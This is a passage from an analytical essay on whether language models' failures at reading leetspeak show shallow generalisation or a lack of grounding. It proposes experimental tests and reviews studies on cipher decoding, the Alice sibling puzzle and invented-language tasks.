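A vision model that accepts both typed text and pictures would allow a better test. Researchers could give it the same sentences in both forms, with and without leetspeak, to separate the effect of leetspeak from the ordinary difficulty of reading text in a picture. Suppose the model restored 60 percent of typed leetspeak sentences and copied 95 percent of typed normal ones, a loss of 35 points. If it scored 85 and 90 percent on pictures, the loss would be only 5 points, and most of the trouble with typed leetspeak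 would come from the input format. If it scored 55 and 90 percent, the loss would again be 35 points, and the format would explain little of the trouble.

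## What nonsensical answers say about generalisation

Nonsensical answers to leetspeak don't on their own show that a model lacks the rule, because a system that has the rule can also write nonsense. The argument's last premise is that they would show this if the model kept failing after researchers had ruled out the form of the input as the cause, since a system without the rule would write nonsense. The argument also needs a definition of "shallow" precise enough that some possible result would count against it.

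### What shallow generalisation predicts

A model's generalisation is deep to the extent that it applies a rule equally well to any material, and shallow if its success depends on how closely a case resembles its training examples. McCoy and colleagues give a simple example of shallow generalisation. The 2023 version of GPT-4 did well with the formula (9/5)x + 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but poorly with another linear formula that has no special use, even though both require only multiplication and addition.

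For leetspeak, the two definitions lead to different predictions.

| Test | If generalisation is shallow | If generalisation is deep |
|---|---|---|
| An invented mapping, with the key in the prompt | Much worse than on ordinary leetspeak | About as good |
| More digits in the sentence | Accuracy per digit falls | Accuracy per digit stays level |
| An improbable sentence | Much worse, with errors that make it more probable | About as good |
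| An explanation of the answer | Often leads to a different answer | Leads to the same answer |

The second test needs a score per digit, because a model is less likely to fully restore a sentence with more digits even if it applies the rule equally well. If errors are independent, researchers can estimate that score as r = S^(1/n), where S is the share of sentences with n digits that the model fully restores. Suppose a model restores 98 percent of digits in light leetspeak but fully restores only 10 percent of sentences with 18 digits. For those sentences r is 88 percent, so the model applies the rule less reliably in heavier leetspeak. Heavier leetspeak also leaves less context for resolving ambiguous digits, so the fairest comparison uses digits with only one reading, such as 3 and 4.

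In the fourth test, a good explanation is weak evidence of depth. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts and then use them, for instance by sorting examples. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time but often failed to use the ones they had just defined. A model could likewise recite the leet table and still misread a sentence. An explanation that contradicts the answer is more informative, because it suggests that the model found the answer some other way.

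Real models can show signs of both kinds of generalisation. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* described how accuracy on shift ciphers would vary with the strategy used. A program that followed the rule exactly would always be right, while a system that made occasional slips would do worse on shifts that take more steps. If a model relied on memorisation, its accuracy would peak at a shift of 13, the most common one online. If it favoured probable text, it would score higher on common words.

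When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning, it showed every pattern except perfect accuracy. Its accuracy ranged from 26 to 70 percent depending on how probable the answer was, and was highest at a shift of 13. But accuracy also rose as the shift went from 20 to 25, apparently because the model could undo a shift of 25 by moving each letter one place forward. That looks more like carrying out steps than remembering examples. GPT-4 also scored almost perfectly on an equivalent task with numbers instead of letters, so it could do the arithmetic it often got wrong in the cipher.

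### Four kinds of wrong answer

The kind of error a model makes can help show whether it lacks the rule, has misread the input or has made a mistake applying a table it has learned. The examples below are invented answers that a model might give to the most heavily altered version of the train sentence, "7h3 1457 7r41n 134v35 47 n1n3."

| Kind of answer | Example | Real or constructed |
|---|---|---|
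| Fluent but different sentence | She sold brown olives to nuns. | Constructed |
| Garbled string | The iast train ieaves at nine. | Constructed |
| Partial decoding | The 1457 train leaves at nine. | Constructed |
| Right decoding, wrong explanation | A clean text, with its odd spellings put down to typing errors | Real (Grok) |

Every word in the sentence about the nuns has the right length and keeps the letters that the digits didn't replace, such as the r and n of "7r41n" in "brown", even though the sentence seems to have nothing to do with the train. A model could hardly write it without reading the characters accurately. But the model lacks the table that matches digits to letters, since it turns 7 into S, D, B and O in different words. A model that couldn't read the input would more likely write a sentence that matched neither the letters nor the lengths. A lapse would usually leave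 most of the sentence intact, as in "The fast train leaves at nine." GPT-4's real answer of "To be or not to be" to a cipher with a shift of 10 is harder to diagnose, because the cipher changed every letter.

"The iast train ieaves at nine" would score zero on exact match, but it is good evidence that the model has the rule. The model turned all 18 digits into letters that the compact leet table allows, and its only mistake was reading two 1s as I instead of L. If it lacked the rule, it would probably turn the same digit into different letters in different places. If it couldn't read the input, it would also get unaltered letters wrong, for example by dropping or doubling them, and its mistakes would tend to appear in different places on each attempt.

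The partial decoding makes some sense, since a timetable might list a 14:57 train. The model translated 1, 4, 5 and 7 correctly elsewhere in the sentence, so it has every substitution it needs for "last". It seems to have mistaken the word for a number, which is a problem with the input. A model that had never learned that 7 can mean T would leave every 7 unchanged and write "7he las7 7rain leaves a7 nine." If the error were a lapse, the leftover digits would vary between attempts.

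The real example comes from the blog Shape of Code. Its author used a program to replace every word in some sentences with a string that sounds like it, hoping to confuse chatbots. The idea "failed hard" with Grok, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Grok said the sentences contained many typographical errors and gave a corrected version beginning "Fashion is cyclical." It decoded the text but did not mention that the spellings followed the sound of the words.

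A model that lacks the rule could still produce this combination by guessing the words from context, but it should then do much worse on improbable sentences. A model might also recognise a word as a whole but be unable to list its characters, or it might get one entry wrong in an otherwise correct table. People would often fail this test too. The students in the masked priming experiments benefited from leetspeak they didn't notice, so they could not have explained how they read it.

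Repeating the question is an easy way to detect lapses. If a model had learned the rule but misapplied it in 70 percent of its attempts, and the attempts were independent, it would have a 97 percent chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. One nonsensical answer to one sentence can't reliably distinguish any of these cases.

### Competence and performance

Cognitive scientists distinguish between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how well someone does on a particular occasion. A student can pass an exam by cheating, or know the subject and fail because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They observe that researchers often suspect models of succeeding without competence but seldom consider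 that a model might fail despite having it.

Millière and Rathkopf describe several ways this can happen. One is that a test makes demands unrelated to the ability in question. If researchers ask a model which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", it may answer wrongly even though it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking to those probabilities for evidence of a model's competence. When Rakshit and colleagues compared the probabilities of the right and wrong answers in their comprehension test, even Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, was perfectly accurate.

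Researchers could do the same with leetspeak. They could show a model the altered train sentence and compare the probabilities it assigns to "The last train leaves at nine" and "The fast train leaves at nine". A model that writes nonsense when asked for the answer might still give the right sentence the higher probability. But choosing between two sentences is easier than producing one, so a good result would show only that the model had some of the competence it needed.

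A model may also need more computation than the test allows. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental model that can refine its internal state many times before answering. It had to complete a sentence about somebody who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few rounds of refinement it favoured "jars", and after more rounds it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks". The early mistake would have been poor evidence that the model couldn't solve the problem.

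Finally, one process in a network can interfere with another. Some small models trained on clock arithmetic formed a general method for adding, but memorised answers disrupted it until later in training. Similarly, what a model has learned about 4 as a number could interfere with reading 4 as A in leetspeak.

A dispute over letter puzzles shows how hard it can be to separate these explanations. In one puzzle, the solver must work out what MNO becomes if ABC becomes ABE. Webb and colleagues found that models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models' scores fell. They took this as evidence that models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the shuffled alphabet, which models did badly without a computer program to help. People have to keep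 track of positions too, but they can look back at the alphabet. An invented leet mapping requires looking up digits rather than counting positions, so a steep drop in scores there would be harder to blame on counting.

Saying that a model has hidden competence can excuse any failure unless the claim leads to a prediction. Someone who blames a failure on too little computation, for example, should expect the model to improve when it gets more. The opposite mistake is "anthropofabulation", the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term for judging other minds or machines against an inflated picture of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of expecting near-perfect scores from models while overlooking people's own mistakes.

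#### When nobody can read the text

People who can't read a sentence can say so, whereas a language model always produces something. At each step it calculates a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens add up to 1 however uncertain it is, so there is always a token to choose. A model can write "I can't read this", but only if its training has made those words likely enough in that situation. An instruction to decode the sentence makes an attempt more likely.

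Writing nonsense instead of giving up can make a model look worse than a person who decodes just as well. If each decodes 60 sentences out of 100, but the person gives up on the rest while the model writes nonsense for them, their accuracy is the same. Only the model's nonsense looks like evidence of shallow generalisation. A fair test would either let both decline to answer or make both guess.

Odd answers can also come from a vague instruction. *Examining Chat GPT with nonwords and machine psycholinguistic techniques* gave ChatGPT Spanish words that looked like invented words in English and asked for a word that sounded similar. After the first few trials, ChatGPT mostly answered with Spanish words. When the prompt asked for an English word, it mostly gave English words that differed from the original by a single sound. The Spanish answers had also been correct, though an English speaker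 might not have expected them.

### Alice's brothers and sisters

The best case for the shallow reading comes from a puzzle in ordinary English. Alice has N brothers and M sisters. How many sisters does Alice's brother have? The answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to dozens of models, changing only the numbers and asking each version at least 30 times.

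GPT-4 averaged 48 percent, but it was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another. Chance can't explain such a gap. If GPT-4 had a 50 percent chance of success on every version, about 95 percent of results from 60 attempts would fall between 37 and 63 percent. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had slightly higher averages and also varied widely, while most of the other conventional models scored below 40 percent.

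Nezhurina and colleagues tested whether the models could do the individual steps of the problem. They kept the description of the family but asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that had scored near zero on the original question did well on these, and the large swings mostly disappeared. So the models could read the numbers, add them and identify Alice as a girl. The new questions tested every step except counting Alice among her brother's sisters. The models sometimes did that correctly, but their success depended on the numbers in the problem, which should have made no difference.

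Training on similar problems could also produce misleading success. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle, and its score rose from near zero to near 100 percent on most versions. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but it still did poorly on a closely related puzzle with both characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month after the researchers published the original puzzle, showed the same pattern without the researchers' extra training, perhaps because the puzzle was already in its training data.

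Models that reason in writing did better, but many still struggled with a version about friends instead of siblings. The table compares their scores with those on MATH-500, a set of much harder maths problems.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Llama 70B | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
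| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The distilled Qwen model, which is smaller than DeepSeek-R1 and learned from text that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, solved almost none of the easy puzzles but almost all of the hard problems. This is hard to reconcile with a general ability to reason.

Wrong answers often came with confident explanations, and some weak models reached the right number by faulty reasoning. Both results support the idea that an explanation can be a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. But when the better models were right, their reasoning was usually right too. Nezhurina and colleagues accept that even conventional models could sometimes reason correctly, but describe that ability as fragile. Their results therefore show that a model can have a rule without using it reliably, and that the content of a problem can determine whether the model uses it.

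The puzzles are limited evidence about models in general. The researchers say the main limitation of their study is the small variety of versions. The models they tested date from 2025 or before, and two of the strongest, o1-preview and o3-mini, scored above 70 percent with only small fluctuations. Similar puzzles may have been in those two models' training data. Leetspeak also changes the tokens, which the Alice puzzle does not. A comparable leetspeak test would use several sentences with the same substitutions, the same number of digits and equally common words. If a model always read one sentence correctly and never another, random slips couldn't explain the difference.

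### Rules that no text has followed

The opposing case rests on tasks in which familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to models in words, without giving examples of the output. The title refers to the claim that language models only recombine patterns of text. The researchers tested a strong version of that claim, that surface patterns, such as which tokens occur together, explain everything a model does.

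One experiment used a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. The first prompt only asked for a story. The second included the list but asked for a story in ordinary English, and the third presented the listed pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. The table shows the median share of the stories' letter pairs that were on the list.

| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Story in the new language |
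|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |

If the models had only repeated unusual text from the prompt, the last two columns would be similar. These columns did not clearly differ for Llama 3 70B, the only model not trained to follow instructions. In another experiment, models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb in a sentence and mark it with "-qw". When the prompt also said that the second verb should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar verb pairs.

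The hardest tasks involved translating between invented languages with 15 or more rules. In one task, "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, so copying the ending would change the tense. Every model came closer to the answer key than random strings did. A second task replaced letters with numbers and punctuation, and scores fell sharply. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with reasoning had a median of 0.65 and GPT-4o had 0.06, while OLMo and Llama scored 0. Qwen3 sometimes matched the answer key exactly.

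Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers and found only one of them, in unrelated contexts, so memorisation is a poor explanation for the exact matches. A few clear successes are enough to refute the claim that models can use only surface patterns, but they don't show that models usually do more. The researchers conclude that familiar forms still strongly influence what models write.

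The fall on the number task resembles trouble with heavy leetspeak, since both use digits in unfamiliar roles. But the researchers point out that a wrong answer can't show whether a model failed to represent the rules or had trouble producing the required forms. Tasks whose answers split into more tokens also tended to be harder. The result for Qwen3 helps a little. It did far worse with its reasoning turned off, so its failure in that mode can't mean that it was incapable of following the rules. Reading leetspeak should be easier than this task in one respect, because the model has to write only ordinary English.

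### Pattern matching in models and people

The two studies fit into a wider dispute that Millière and Buckner (2026) survey in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Millière and Buckner set aside the idea that models simply look up stored answers, since models write new text. They take more seriously the view that models interpolate, handling cases close to their training examples but failing on distant ones. The Alice puzzle supports this view, but Qwen3's exact translations count against its strictest form.

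Whether a case is close to the training data or distant from it depends on how one measures similarity. The string "7r41n" is rare, but it follows a familiar rule, so a model that reads it correctly is extrapolating if similarity is measured by strings and interpolating if it is measured by rules. A critic who argues that models generalise shallowly must therefore choose the measure before the test, or they could call every success familiar and every failure unfamiliar.

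Content can affect how people apply rules, too. Millière and Buckner recount that people more readily accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and that they find a well-known logic puzzle easier when it is about underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers. Language models show similar effects. A model's lower score on improbable sentences would therefore distinguish it from people only if people took the same test and did better.

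There is also evidence that a network can have both a general method and a bias towards familiar content. Some models have a circuit, a set of connected parts, that solves simple logical arguments whatever their subject, but knowledge stored elsewhere in the model can override the circuit. If leetspeak works the same way, a model could have a general rule for reading it and still answer as if it didn't.

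Looking inside the model would test this more directly than sorting its answers. Millière and Buckner describe a method for finding out whether an error comes from a mistaken internal representation. To apply it to leetspeak, researchers would train a simple classifier to tell from the hidden state whether the model was treating a 4 as a number or a letter. They would then shift the state towards "letter" and see whether the answer improved. If "The 1457 train" became "The last train", the model must already have had everything else it needed to read the word.

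How deeply a model generalises can also vary from one rule to another. Models that had seen only sentences with the subject next to the verb still made verbs agree with subjects many words away. Other models failed almost completely on sentences nested more deeply than those in their training, though quirks of the test may have caused some of those failures. So even a clear case of shallow generalisation in leetspeak would support a claim about only one rule in one model. A claim about language models as a whole would require similar results for many different rules.

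### Whether the failure shows a lack of grounding

Leivada and colleagues conclude instead from the same failure that models lack grounded cognition. Shallow generalisation would not establish that, because a person with all the experience of the world that the hypothesis requires can also fail at leetspeak. For example, a railway worker who reads only Chinese knows a great deal about last trains but could not understand "7h3 1457 7r41n".

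Researchers also disagree about whether models lack grounding, though none of their positions predicts whether a model will read a 4 as an A. Some philosophers hold that a word refers to something through a chain of use that leads back to the thing, which is how people can talk about Aristotle without having met him. Millière and Buckner explain that a model might inherit such links from the people who wrote its training text. Others reply that a model can't learn meaning from text alone, or that referring requires intentions that models don't have.

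The masked priming experiments suggest that people rely heavily on visual resemblance when they read leetspeak, since look-alike digits helped readers far more than other digits did, even without a sentence for context. Knowing what a 4 looks like is very different from knowing what happens when the last train leaves, which is the kind of knowledge meant by the "world behind words" in the paper's title. A defender of the hypothesis could still count seeing as a kind of grounding, since it is a form of sensory experience.

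A model might even learn something about shapes without seeing them. Lee and Lim accepted that a stronger text-only model from the same family could weaken their case by doing better on the H-Test, because this would suggest that it had learned how language looks and sounds without seeing or hearing it.

Braille readers could help to separate knowledge of letter shapes from knowledge of language and the world. In braille, a 4 is a number sign followed by the pattern for D, so it doesn't resemble an A. People who have been blind from birth know as much about trains and judges as anyone else. If they found unfamiliar leetspeak hard to read in braille but could decode it once they had the substitution table, the missing shapes would explain the difficulty. If they read it easily from the start, knowledge of language and the world would matter more than the priming experiments suggest, which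 would give some support to the hypothesis behind the leet task.
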